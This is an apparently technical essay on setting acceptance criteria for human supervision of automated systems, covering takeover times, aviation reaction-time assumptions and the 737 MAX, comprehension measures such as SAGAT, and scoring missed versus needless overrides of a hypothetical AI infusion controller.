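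### When no response is fast enough

Sherry and Bashatah also looked at 48 road accidents from a US government crash database, but could use only 35. They excluded the other 13 for reasons such as missing data or the operator never intervening, so their analysis of timing leaves out some of the worst failures of supervision.

Ten of the usable cases were rear-end crashes. In seven, no braking could have prevented the collision. The car was going too fast or the hazard appeared too late, so the driver would have had to slow down at more than 0.7 g. In the other three, harder braking would have prevented the crash.

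No criterion for human performance could have helped in those seven cases. Before recruiting anyone for a trial, a developer should therefore check whether the machine response alone fits into the time available. If it doesn't, the developer needs a lower speed, a longer-range sensor or a system that brakes by itself. The developer still has to count these hazards in the mission risk. If one AI failure in five leaves the operator no time, override effectiveness cannot exceed 80%, however good the operators are.

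The seven-in-ten figure is weak evidence of how common such hazards are, because a crash database contains only the interventions that failed and ten cases is a small sample. The calculation also covers only braking, although Sherry and Bashatah list changing lanes as another possible intervention. In the rear-end crash they describe in detail, the only automation they list as active was a forward-collision warning, so the driver was probably driving rather than supervising.

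### Where aviation's three seconds came from

Aircraft manufacturers have long used fixed figures for how quickly pilots respond. These figures are in advisory circulars, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes acceptable ways to comply with US airworthiness rules. The rules for large aircraft require that flying the aircraft not take exceptional skill, strength or alertness, but they don't state a response time.

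The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014) describes failure tests for autopilots and related systems. Testers introduce a failure, and after the pilot recognises its effects, a set reaction time must pass before the pilot begins to recover. The reaction time is three seconds in climb, cruise, descent and holding, one second in manoeuvring flight and on approach, and zero just before landing.

Before this, the pilot has to recognize the failure, and the FAA gives no single figure for how long that takes. For a "hardover", a failure that quickly drives a control to its limit, recognition should normally take at least one second, and a manufacturer that assumes less has to justify it. For slower failures, the time depends on what the instruments show. The FAA warns that a gradual sideways deviation in cruise may go unnoticed for a significant time unless the aircraft has an alert for excessive bank.

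These figures are easy to mix up. One of Sherry and Bashatah's slides labels the three-second and one-second reaction times as recognition times, which leaves out a second or more of the total delay. They also trace the three seconds to 1968. The figure is in the FAA's *Automatic Pilot System Approval* of that year, but it predates October 1965, when the FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* described it as a value accepted in past certification programmes. Neither circular cites an experiment.

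The FAA considered three seconds reasonable because operating procedures at the time required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and its autopilot constantly. Earlier programmes had started timing from the aircraft's response, which engineers measured with an accelerometer or similar instrument. Pilots have no such instrument, so the FAA started timing when the pilot recognised the malfunction. This made the test harder for the aircraft, because the recognition time was now added to the three seconds.

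The test pilot must wait three seconds after recognising the failure before starting the recovery, and engineers then check whether the aircraft stays within its limits. The test can show that the aircraft tolerates this delay, but not that an airline pilot would respond that quickly.

The assumption can still help set limits on autopilot use. On approaches without vertical guidance, if the autopilot has no protection against its own failures, the FAA typically sets the minimum height for using it at 50 feet above the runway or twice the height lost in the failure test, whichever is greater. If the aircraft lost 100 feet in the test before recovering, the pilot would have to fly by hand below 200 feet. This limits autopilot use to heights at which the pilot should have time to recover, with a margin.

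But the original justification has weakened. Sherry and Bashatah argue that autopilots have become so reliable that crews may no longer watch them as closely as they did in the 1960s. A test pilot also knows that a malfunction is coming. The early circulars forbade testers to tell the pilot when they were introducing a failure on an approach, but allowed the pilot to know the purpose of the flight.

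### How the assumptions failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false sensor reading activated MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The FAA set up an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine how it had certified the system. The panel published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

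Bellamy (2019) reported from the review that the safety analysis assumed a pilot would respond to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move only a little over one degree in that time, which the pilot should easily overcome. According to BNN Bloomberg's *How a Dumbed Down Calculation Helped Boeing Certify 737 Max Jet*, the four seconds came from FAA guidance and consisted of one second to recognise the problem and three to react. In the FAA's autopilot circular, one second is the shortest recognition time that a manufacturer can normally assume for a sudden failure, but the MCAS analysis used it as the time a pilot would actually take.

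The panel found no studies to support the FAA's recognition and reaction times. It cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the emergency. It also warned that modern aircraft can fail in subtle ways and that automation can hide a malfunction from the crew. A small change in the assumed reaction time matters because at eight seconds the stabiliser would have moved more than two degrees. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft discusses a 10-second MCAS test scenario by Boeing's test pilot under the heading "catastrophic".

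The pilots also had to deal with several alerts at once, as well as a moving stabiliser. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, found that their responses did not match the assumptions in the safety assessment, and that FAA guidance gave manufacturers no clear direction on the effect of multiple simultaneous alerts. According to Aerospace America, the NTSB concluded that the combination of alerts did not prompt the crews to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Boeing had not tested pilots with all the alerts that such a failure could produce. If a trial introduces a failure without its side effects, operators face an easier task than they would in a real failure.

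A pilot could also respond correctly and soon face the same hazard again. In the original design, MCAS reset when the pilot released the electric trim switch after using it to correct the stabiliser. If the false reading continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Where a failure can repeat, testers should measure the time until the operator has ended the hazard permanently, which in this case meant disabling the system.

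Boeing changed the software so that MCAS no longer issues repeated commands and the flight computer disables it for the rest of the flight when the sensors disagree too much. These changes reduce how often the pilot has to intervene and how difficult it is to do so, but they don't make the four-second assumption correct.

AIN (2019) reported that the panel asked the FAA to establish appropriate recognition and reaction times because the existing ones were decades old. The NTSB issued seven recommendations, including that manufacturers test how pilots respond to all the alerts a failure may cause. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which calls for safety assessments that consider realistic pilot response times. The FAA's autopilot circular, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), is still active.

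A standard delay longer than four seconds would be safer, but it would still be a guess about how quickly pilots would respond to a failure nobody had tested in that cockpit. The NTSB's approach is better because it requires evidence from pilots facing that failure.

### Timed demonstrations with a margin

Nuclear regulators ask plants for this kind of evidence. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) covers actions operators take outside the control room after a fire, such as closing a valve by hand or pulling a circuit breaker. These actions usually take minutes rather than seconds, but the comparison between time available and time needed is the same.

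The NRC distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if operators can complete it in the time available, so one success in three attempts would show feasibility. It is reliable only if different crews can do it under varying conditions with a high success rate. "The operator can override" is normally a claim about feasibility, but a safety case must show reliability.

The plant estimates the time available, for instance from how quickly a fire could damage equipment. It then times a randomly selected, established crew carrying out the whole action, including diagnosis, fetching tools, travelling and checking that the action worked. If the crew takes too long, the plant can move the tools closer, assign more people, or install a fire barrier instead of relying on people. Even if the crew finishes in time, the plant has to account for whatever the demonstration left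 out.

A demonstration can leave out conditions that a real fire may bring, such as smoke, water on the floor, a stiff valve or a locked door. It can also miss how people differ in strength, in how they cope with stress and in how comfortable they are in breathing apparatus. An expert panel that advised the NRC in 2004 wanted plants to include as many of these factors as possible. It said operators who would need breathing apparatus should wear it in the demonstration and start as far away as they reasonably might be. The panel also warned against choosing the most recently trained crew and letting it prepare.

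The panel worked through examples to estimate how much extra time the remaining uncertainties required. In one, two operators protected a cooling system by pulling breakers and closing a valve, which took 24 minutes in the assumed demonstration. The panel estimated that these actions would take 1.25 to about 2 times as long in a real fire. In a harder version, the fire had already closed three valves that the operators had to reopen. The panel added between 11 and 27.5 minutes to a demonstrated time of 32 minutes, an increase of 35% to 86%. It concluded that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time.

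The NRC published this factor of two as an illustration and explicitly did not require it. Industry groups had objected to a single margin. They argued that fire analyses already contained many pessimistic assumptions, so a further margin would be excessive. The NRC replied that the uncertainties were real, but that plants could deal with them in different ways. The more of them a plant covers in its demonstration or in a cautious estimate of the time available, the less extra time it has to add. I'd be wary

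 of a plant that claimed to need none.

The industry standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, last revised in 2019, builds in a margin differently from NUREG-1852, which adds one to a measured time. The 1994 edition, which the NRC cites, sets time intervals for designers to use when they rely on an operator's action. These intervals are meant to be longer than real operators need to act correctly, so the design includes a margin from the start.

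Doubling a demonstrated time does not guarantee that fewer than 0.1% of interventions will be late. If intervention times follow a lognormal distribution and the demonstrated time equals the median, doubling it limits late interventions to 0.1% only when the log standard deviation is about 0.22 or less. At 0.3, about 1% of interventions are late, and at 0.5, about 8%. One demonstration also can't show whether the crew was typical. If the crew was faster than three-quarters of its colleagues and the log standard deviation is 0.3, about 5% of crews would take longer than the doubled time.

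A factor of two may well be enough for a rehearsed procedure that takes half an hour, where small delays partly average out. It is less convincing for a nurse or driver who has seconds to notice something unexpected. A hospital could use the same method without adopting the factor of two. It would start a nurse at another patient's bed, time the whole correction, and repeat the test with enough nurses to see how much their times vary.

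### Why a fast takeover can still be a poor one

The main meta-analysis of how long drivers need to take over from automation, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* by Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019), covered 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device such as a phone or looking at another task, and when the car gave them only a visual warning or no warning. They were faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

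Drivers were also faster when the situation was more urgent. The time they take depends partly on the time available, because people often use extra time when they have it. A trial therefore has to reproduce the urgency of the real hazard. Otherwise, a developer could wrongly assume that drivers will respond to a gentle warning as quickly as they do in an emergency, or conclude from unhurried responses that they would fail in an emergency.

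Zhang and colleagues found that average takeover times and their standard deviations rose together, so conditions that slow the typical driver tend to slow the slowest drivers even more. An average of 2.7 seconds therefore gives little assurance that the ten seconds' warning UN rules generally provide in cars with automated lane keeping is enough for the slowest drivers.

Takeover time usually ends when the driver first steers, brakes or takes hold of the wheel, but the car may still be in danger at that point. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, note that reaction time and whether the driver's eyes are on the road only weakly predict how well the driver then controls the car. They also cite an earlier study that used richer data, including physiological measurements, to predict good or bad control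 within a three-second window. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was only 64%, where 100% would be perfect.

Their own model includes three reasons a driver may handle the first seconds badly: misjudging distances, overreacting to objects approaching quickly, and a delay between deciding on a movement and making it. A driver with any of these problems may touch the controls promptly and still brake too gently or swerve. The model updates its estimates of all three from the driver's actions, so that the car could step in if the takeover is about to go wrong.

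Sun and colleagues tested it with 41 people in a setup that combined a vehicle with simulation. It identified more of the hazardous takeovers, and did so earlier, than versions that did not adapt to the driver. Its estimates also matched changes in the drivers' eye movements. It is promising as a safeguard, but a developer who relied on it would have to test it together with the driver, because the car would make some of the successful recoveries.

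The simplest remedy is for the acceptance criterion to measure the time until the driver has the car under control, rather than the time until the driver first responds. Suppose one driver grabs the wheel after 1.5 seconds, swerves towards the next lane and needs another 6 seconds to steady the car. A second driver takes the wheel after 3 seconds, checks the mirror and has the car under control 2 seconds later. The first driver reacts faster but takes 7.5 seconds in total to regain control, compared with 5 for the second. The criterion should also limit how sharply the driver may brake or steer and how close the car may come to others, because a driver can regain control within the time available and still force someone else off the road.

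## How is comprehension measured, and does it predict good intervention?

A nurse who believes a false blood-pressure reading may leave a harmful dose alone even with plenty of time to correct it. This nurse lacks comprehension, which means a correct understanding of what the AI is doing, what it cannot do and what will happen next. Most ways of measuring comprehension come from research on situation awareness, much of it on pilots and air traffic controllers. Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness, the most widely used, has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and projecting what will happen next.

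*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) illustrates Endsley's three levels of situation awareness with an air traffic controller. The controller perceives where each aircraft is, understands where it is meant to go and how the weather affects it, and projects whether its path will cross another's. Endsley calls only the second level "comprehension", but someone supervising an AI needs all three.

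When an AI does part of the work, the operator also has to understand the AI's current mode, the reasons for its actions, its limits and its next action. Testers of the infusion controller could ask questions like these.

| What the nurse needs to know | Level | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode | Perceiving | Is the controller changing the dose in bed 2 itself, or only suggesting changes? |
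| Reasons | Understanding | Which reading led to the last dose increase? |
| Limits | Understanding | Could the controller tell if that reading were false? |
| Next action | Projecting | If the reading stays the same, will the dose be higher, lower or unchanged in two minutes? |

*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* says that questions should be relevant and clear, and that testers should be able to mark the answers right or wrong. Answers about an AI's reasons are difficult to mark, because nobody may know exactly why a neural network raised a dose, and the AI's own explanation may be wrong. It is safer to ask which input mattered, because testers can check the answer by changing that input in the simulator and seeing whether the dose changes.

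### Freezing the simulation, or asking while it runs

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what operators know by questioning them during pauses in a simulation. Testers first interview experts about the operator's goals, the decisions those goals involve and the information each decision needs, and use the results to write questions. During the trial, they freeze the simulation at moments the operator can't predict, hide the displays, ask some of the questions and restart. They mark the answers against the simulator's record of what was actually happening.

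Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, found that in 85.5% of 152 studies, SAGAT detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, for example between two display designs. The figure was 94% in the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with real freezes, enough participants and separate scores for each level or question. Both percentages assume that the predicted differences were real. A hospital that asks all its questions at the end of the shift and adds the answers into one total would probably get a much less useful result.

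In Endsley's review, none of the 11 studies that tested whether SAGAT's freezes harm performance found that they did. Other reviewers still consider SAGAT intrusive. A working hospital ward can't be frozen, so Green and colleagues suggest adding short simulator sessions to a live trial.

Freezes can also alert nurses to the failure being tested. A nurse who has just answered a question about false readings may check the sensor. Testers should mix that question with others, also ask it when the sensor is working, and leave some AI failures without a freeze. If nurses catch noticeably more failures after a freeze than without one, the questions are helping them.

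The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) keeps the simulation running and the displays visible. The operator sees that a question is waiting, accepts it when free, and answers. Testers measure how long a correct answer takes. A nurse who has forgotten the dose but finds it on the screen in two seconds does well, which seems fair because nurses can also check screens on the ward. *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* developed SPAM questions by breaking the controllers' work, such as handling a departing aircraft, into steps and sorting the steps by Endsley's levels.

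With SPAM, people answer when they are least busy, so it may miss the moments when they are most likely to overlook a failure. Endsley found that it detected only 64% of predicted differences and worsened performance or workload in 6 of 15 studies. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 systematic reviews, suggests SAGAT as current best practice and reports that evidence for most other tools is limited.

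Eye tracking and other physiological measures don't require asking people questions. But a nurse can look at a false reading and believe it, so gaze mainly shows what the nurse may have perceived. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, studied two measures of brain activity as possible alternatives to freezing a simulation.

### Mental models and self-reports

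SAGAT and SPAM test what an operator knows at a particular moment. A mental-model test covers how the operator believes the system works in general, and testers can give it on paper before the trial. They might ask a nurse: "The pressure sensor has slipped and reads 20 points too low. Will the controller stop, sound an alarm or raise the dose?" The nurse can answer correctly and still not notice when a patient's sensor has slipped.

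In self-reports, operators rate their own awareness. In the best-known, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had available. SART is easy to administer and doesn't interrupt the task. But people don't know what they have missed, and critics argue that SART largely measures workload. Green and colleagues cite a meta-analysis suggesting that SART scores do not predict scores on objective questions, and they caution against relying on surveys when awareness is critical.

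*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) combined self-reports with a realistic silent failure. In each of eight automated drives, the simulated car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered into the rider's path unless the driver intervened. Afterwards, the 24 drivers rated from 1 to 10 whether they had "sufficient understanding" of the car's behaviour. The rating is useful for learning how drivers experienced the automation, but it is a weak measure of comprehension because a driver could give a 9 without knowing that the car sometimes fails to detect motorcycles.

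### Mode confusion

Van der Ploeg and colleagues use "mode confusion" for any mismatch between what a user believes about a system and what is true, not only for confusion about which functions are active. They describe three causes. A driver may misread the car's behaviour, and think adaptive cruise control is slowing for traffic when the car is only losing speed on a hill. A driver may not know what the system can do, and expect automatic emergency braking to detect animals when it detects only vehicles. Or a driver may not see the danger in a limitation, and look away from the road even though the system can't handle a complicated merge.

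Knowing what the modes do is different from knowing which one is active. A nurse might explain both modes of the infusion controller perfectly and still think it is only suggesting a dose when it is already changing it. The nurse would see the wrong dose on the screen and wait to be asked to approve it. The mode question in the table would detect this mistake, which a mental-model test would miss.

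Mode confusion is hard to infer from behaviour alone. A driver who takes over slowly may be confused about the mode, tired or inattentive. Van der Ploeg and colleagues conclude that no single method fully captures mode confusion. They describe a 2020 method that combines a knowledge questionnaire with data on where drivers look and how they drive. The hospital could similarly have the controller switch modes during the trial, then ask the nurse which mode it is in and observe what the nurse does next.

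More automation can also make it harder for operators to understand the situation. In an early experiment by Endsley, which Green and colleagues describe, operators monitoring a fully automated system understood the situation less well than those working with partial or no automation. A comprehension score from a trial with less automation than the system in use may therefore be too high.

### Do the scores predict performance?

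Endsley's 2021 review gives average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If those figures were right, a hospital could reasonably use comprehension scores to judge the system.

Endsley's average correlations are probably much too high. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, pointed out that Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. When they included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Individual results could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.19 to 0.66.

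Endsley also gave a paper full marks for predictiveness if even one of its correlations was significant. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that if the true correlation were 0.29, such a paper would have about an 80% chance of earning full marks. The true correlation may be lower than 0.29, because 14 of the papers omitted a total of 139 results or described them only as not significant.

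Endsley made the selection because not every aspect of awareness matters for every measure of performance. That is fair, since knowing the patient's temperature won't help a nurse spot a bad pressure reading. But choosing the relevant results after seeing which ones were significant makes the theory almost impossible to disprove. Testers can instead decide before the trial which questions are relevant to which AI failures.

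A full meta-analysis by much of the same team, Bakdash (2021), covered 678 correlations between awareness and performance, drawn from 77 papers and ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 0.60. The team warned that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. Yuan, Zhao and Jia (2026) combined 87 studies published from 2000 to 2024 and also found a moderate positive association.

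A correlation of 0.26 is too weak for judging whether an operator will perform well. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of operators in the top half for awareness will also be in the top half for performance, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.46, that figure would be about 65%. These averages cover task performance in general, so they don't measure how well comprehension predicts whether a nurse will stop a particular AI failure. The wide range suggests that comprehension may predict this well for some systems and not at all for others.

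### Awareness and spare capacity in 57 drivers

Whether comprehension predicts good intervention may depend partly on what the operator has to do. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tested 57 drivers in a simulator and analysed 466 takeovers in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. Each driver faced nine situations, combining three levels of traffic with three versions of a memory task. The automated car beeped and displayed a message seven seconds before it would have hit a crash scene ahead, and the driver had to take over and change lanes.

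The researchers measured situation awareness, using questions based on SART and eye tracking, and spare capacity, the driver's ability to handle the task minus the task's difficulty. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict how each takeover went, first from the driver's age, experience and other characteristics, and then with awareness or spare capacity added.

| What the model predicted | Reduction in error from adding awareness | Reduction in error from adding spare capacity |
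|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 9% | Not significant |
| Time to look at the road | 10% | Not significant |
| Time to the first deliberate driving action | 6% | 12% |
| Sharpest steering | Not significant | 10% |
| Hardest acceleration | Not significant | 14% |
| Hardest braking | Not significant | 13% |
| Closest approach to a collision, in seconds | Not significant | Not significant |

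Awareness helped predict the quick reactions, while spare capacity was better at predicting how smoothly people drove afterwards. Neither helped predict how close the car came to a collision, which is probably the most important result for safety. Liang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which greater awareness also did not improve takeover quality.

This is weaker evidence against measuring comprehension than it may appear. The drivers answered no right-or-wrong questions about the situation, and the best predictor of a quick button press was how alert they said they had been. They gave their ratings after the takeover, so having just braked hard may have led some to rate the task as more difficult. Every driver also heard beeps warning of a problem. Comprehension should matter more when an AI fails without warning, which this experiment didn't test.

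The spare-capacity results give testers a reason to also record workload. A nurse who fully understands the fault may still correct it badly while looking after two other patients.

### Deriving a pass mark for comprehension

Because the general evidence is mixed, a hospital that wants a pass mark for comprehension has to show that comprehension matters for its own system. It can compare how often nurses stop AI failures they understand with how often they stop failures they don't.

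Before the trial, testers choose the answers that will count as understanding a failure. In the false-reading scenario, the nurse might have to know that the dose rose because of the pressure reading and that the reading doesn't fit the patient's other signs. Testers freeze the simulation after the failure begins, ask their questions and resume it. They then record whether the nurse corrects the dose in time. Suppose 200 AI failures produce these invented results.

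| Did the nurse understand? | AI failures | Corrected in time | Override effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 140 | 133 | 95% |
| No | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| All | 200 | 163 | 81.5% |

Overall override effectiveness depends on the share of failures that nurses understand (c), the success rate when they understand (E_u) and the success rate when they don't (E_n):

E = c × E_u + (1 − c) × E_n

Solving for the lowest share that meets the required effectiveness gives:

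c_min = (E_min − E_n) / (E_u − E_n)

With the hospital's 90% threshold, c_min is (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or about 89%. Nurses understood only 70% of the failures in the trial, so comprehension would have to rise by about 19 percentage points. If nurses who didn't understand a failure succeeded 80% of the time instead of 50%, 67% comprehension would be enough. If nurses who did understand succeeded only 88% of the time instead of 95%, the system could not reach 90% even if nurses understood every failure.

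The result is sensitive to small errors. With 133 successes in 140 attempts, the true success rate among nurses who understood could plausibly be as low as 90%, even if the attempts were independent. If it were 90%, nurses would have to understand every failure.

The comparison also doesn't prove that understanding caused the better results. Nurses who understood may have been more experienced or faced more obvious failures. If so, teaching everyone the right answers would raise the comprehension score without reducing the number of patients at risk. The hospital can test this by giving a randomly chosen half of its nurses a clearer display or extra training. If understanding is the cause, raising their comprehension from 70% to 89% should raise their override effectiveness from 81.5% to about 90%. If it doesn't, the hospital should drop the comprehension pass mark.

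Even a well-supported pass mark for comprehension shouldn't replace the one for overrides, because a trial that produces both figures has already measured how well nurses override the controller, which is what the hospital cares about. Comprehension is more useful as an additional requirement for failures that are too numerous or too rare to test one by one. A nurse who can correctly predict what the controller will do with five different bad readings is more likely to cope with a sixth, but the hospital should check that assumption too, using a few unfamiliar failures.

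### Explaining why overrides failed

Comprehension scores are easier to justify for diagnosing failures than for deciding whether to accept a system. Diagnosis doesn't require them to predict every result, and a mistaken diagnosis leads to a poor repair that the next trial should expose, rather than to the approval of an unsafe system.

In the example, nurses missed 37 failures. They had understood seven of these, so the hospital should look at the pump's controls, the nurses' workload and whether they felt allowed to intervene. They had not understood the other 30, and their answers at each level can help narrow down why. A nurse who didn't know the dose had changed may need a better alarm. One who knew, but trusted the false reading, may need to see a second measurement next to it. One who spotted the false reading but expected the controller to correct itself needs to learn the controller's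 limits.

On these figures, better comprehension could have prevented at most 27 of the 37 misses. If nurses had understood all 60 of the failures they misunderstood, and had corrected 95% of them, they would have corrected 57 instead of 30. Preventing the other ten misses would need a different solution.

### Acting on an alert without understanding it

One objection is that operators often don't need to understand a failure to stop it. If the pump displays "Pressure sensor fault: switch to manual", a nurse can press the button and protect the patient without knowing anything about the controller. A safe system could be rejected if nurses also had to explain the fault, and a nurse who stops to work out the cause may use up the 90 seconds.

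The objection is right for any failure that reliably triggers an alert with one correct response. For these, the hospital should measure whether nurses respond correctly and in time, and leave comprehension out of the pass mark. If the success rate among nurses who didn't understand is already above the required threshold, comprehension isn't necessary for that kind of failure.

Obeying an alert without knowing its cause stops being safe when the same alert can call for different actions. "Pressure low" might mean that the patient needs more of the drug or that the sensor has slipped, and increasing the dose would be dangerous if the sensor has slipped. It also becomes unreliable when several alerts compete for attention, as they did on the Boeing 737 MAX. A nurse who has switched to manual also needs to know when it is safe to switch back, because the controller may repeat the mistake if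 the sensor is still faulty. An operator who obeys every alert will also obey false ones and override the system needlessly.

Silent failures give the operator no alert to follow. Suppose alerts cover 80% of the controller's failures, and nurses correct 98% of those but only 30% of the silent ones. Override effectiveness is then 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.30, or about 84%. Correcting every failure that triggers an alert would raise it only to 86%. To reach 90% without changing the alerts, nurses would have to correct 58% of the silent failures.

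## How should overrides be scored when missed and needless ones both do harm?

An acceptance criterion has to count needless overrides, in which the operator rejects a correct output, as well as missed ones. If nurses cancelled every dose change that looked slightly unusual, they would correct more silent failures and their override effectiveness would rise. But they would also cancel more correct doses, and a patient whose blood pressure is falling may urgently need one of those doses.

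### Why the override rate is a poor measure

Suppose the infusion controller makes 1,000 dose changes in a trial and 20 of them are wrong. Nurses override 90% of the wrong changes and 5% of the right ones. Each change has one of four outcomes.

| | Nurse overrides | Nurse lets it stand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 18 useful overrides | 2 missed overrides | 20 |
| AI right | 49 needless overrides | 931 correct doses left alone | 980 |
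| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

An override counts as useful only if it prevents harm. If a nurse cancels a wrong dose but enters another harmful one, the case counts as a missed override.

The overall override rate is 6.7%, and the agreement rate, which is the share of outputs the operator accepts, is 93.3%. Both would be the same if the nurses had overridden 67 correct doses and none of the wrong ones. Accuracy is also misleading. The nurses and the controller together reach the right result in 949 of 1,000 cases, or 94.9%, while the controller alone would score 98%. Yet without the nurses, 18 more harmful doses would have reached patients.

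Researchers still use these measures widely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, all of which included at least one better measure. Sixteen also reported accuracy, eight agreement, and eight how often people switched their decision after seeing the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither agreement nor switching accounts for whether the AI was right.

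### Weighing missed overrides against needless ones

If the hospital can put a cost on each kind of error, it can add them up:

loss = missed overrides × cost of a miss + needless overrides × cost of a needless override

If a missed override does 100 times as much harm as a needless one, the loss is 2 × 100 + 49 = 249 when the nurses supervise the controller and 20 × 100 = 2,000 when nobody does. If both errors do equal harm, the loss is 51 with the nurses and 20 without them, so the nurses make things worse. The loss is the same with or without them when a missed override does about 2.7 times as much harm as a needless one (49 ÷ 18).

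The hospital should also compare the result with the loss from overriding every dose, which is roughly what happens when it switches the controller off. At 100 to 1, overriding all 980 correct doses would give a loss of 980, less than half the loss from leaving the controller unsupervised. Nurses whose decisions gave a loss of 1,200 would therefore do better than the unsupervised controller but worse than having no controller.

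Testers deliberately add AI failures to a trial, so it usually contains far more of them than the ward will see. The hospital should therefore apply the trial's two rates, 90% and 5%, to the numbers of right and wrong outputs it expects in use, which can change the conclusion.

The earlier risk calculation left out needless overrides. In it, one in ten uncorrected failures injured the patient, and nurses who corrected 90% of failures just met the limit of one injury per 10,000 patient-days. Suppose the controller also makes 50 correct dose changes per patient-day, and one needless override in 10,000 injures someone. If the same nurses override 5% of the correct changes, they make 25,000 needless overrides in 10,000 patient-days and injure 2.5 patients, while their missed overrides injure one. A miss is 1,000 times as likely to injure a patient as a needless override, but needless overrides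 do more harm in total because nurses have so many more chances to make them.

The hospital could stay within the limit by allowing half an injury for each kind of error. Nurses would then have to correct at least 95% of the wrong changes and override no more than 1% of the right ones.

Separate pass marks for missed and needless overrides are safer than a single loss score. With one score, nurses could make up for missing a fatal failure by leaving enough harmless doses alone. Separate pass marks also work better when the two harms are hard to compare, for instance when needless overrides mostly waste time. The loss score is still a useful check on whether supervision helps overall, provided that the hospital sets the weight of each error before it sees the results.

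### Ability to spot errors and readiness to override

An operator can miss fewer failures by getting better at spotting them or by overriding more readily. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each output seems suspicious to the operator to some degree, and that the operator overrides it when the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap, so at any threshold the operator will accept some wrong outputs or override some correct ones.

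The ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the average suspicion of the two groups in standard deviations. The threshold is c. With H as the share of wrong outputs that the operator overrides and F as the share of right ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A positive c means the operator is reluctant to override. The nurses in the example have a d′ of 2.93 and a c of 0.18.

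The next table keeps their ability the same and changes only the threshold.

| Threshold for overriding | Share of wrong outputs they override | Share of right outputs they override | Loss at 100 to 1 | Loss at equal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 55% | 0.3% | 897 | 12 |
| As in the trial | 90% | 5% | 249 | 51 |
| Low | 96% | 11% | 197 | 110 |
| No nurse | 0% | 0% | 2,000 | 20 |

The high threshold is the best one if both errors cost the same, and the low threshold is the best one at 100 to 1. With equal costs, the same nurses who made things worse would make them better if they overrode only when very sure. The best threshold is:

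c = ln[(share of outputs that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of a needless override ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

Telling nurses to be more vigilant, or to trust the controller more, mainly moves their threshold for overriding. Moving the threshold would not be enough to meet both pass marks of 95% and 1%, which require a d′ of about 3.97. If the nurses in the example lowered their threshold until they caught 95% of the wrong doses, they would also override 10% of the right ones. They need better information, such as a second pressure reading, or better training in recognising a bad dose.

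These formulas assume that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, and they break down when a share is exactly 0% or 100%, as it often is in a small trial. Testers should always report the four counts as well.

An interface can shift a threshold without anyone noticing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some people had no AI. Others received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group had only the exploration tools.

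Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But participants who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than those without AI. The shift in c was 0.19 for a recommendation alone and 0.34 for one with an explanation. Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift, but they took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different.

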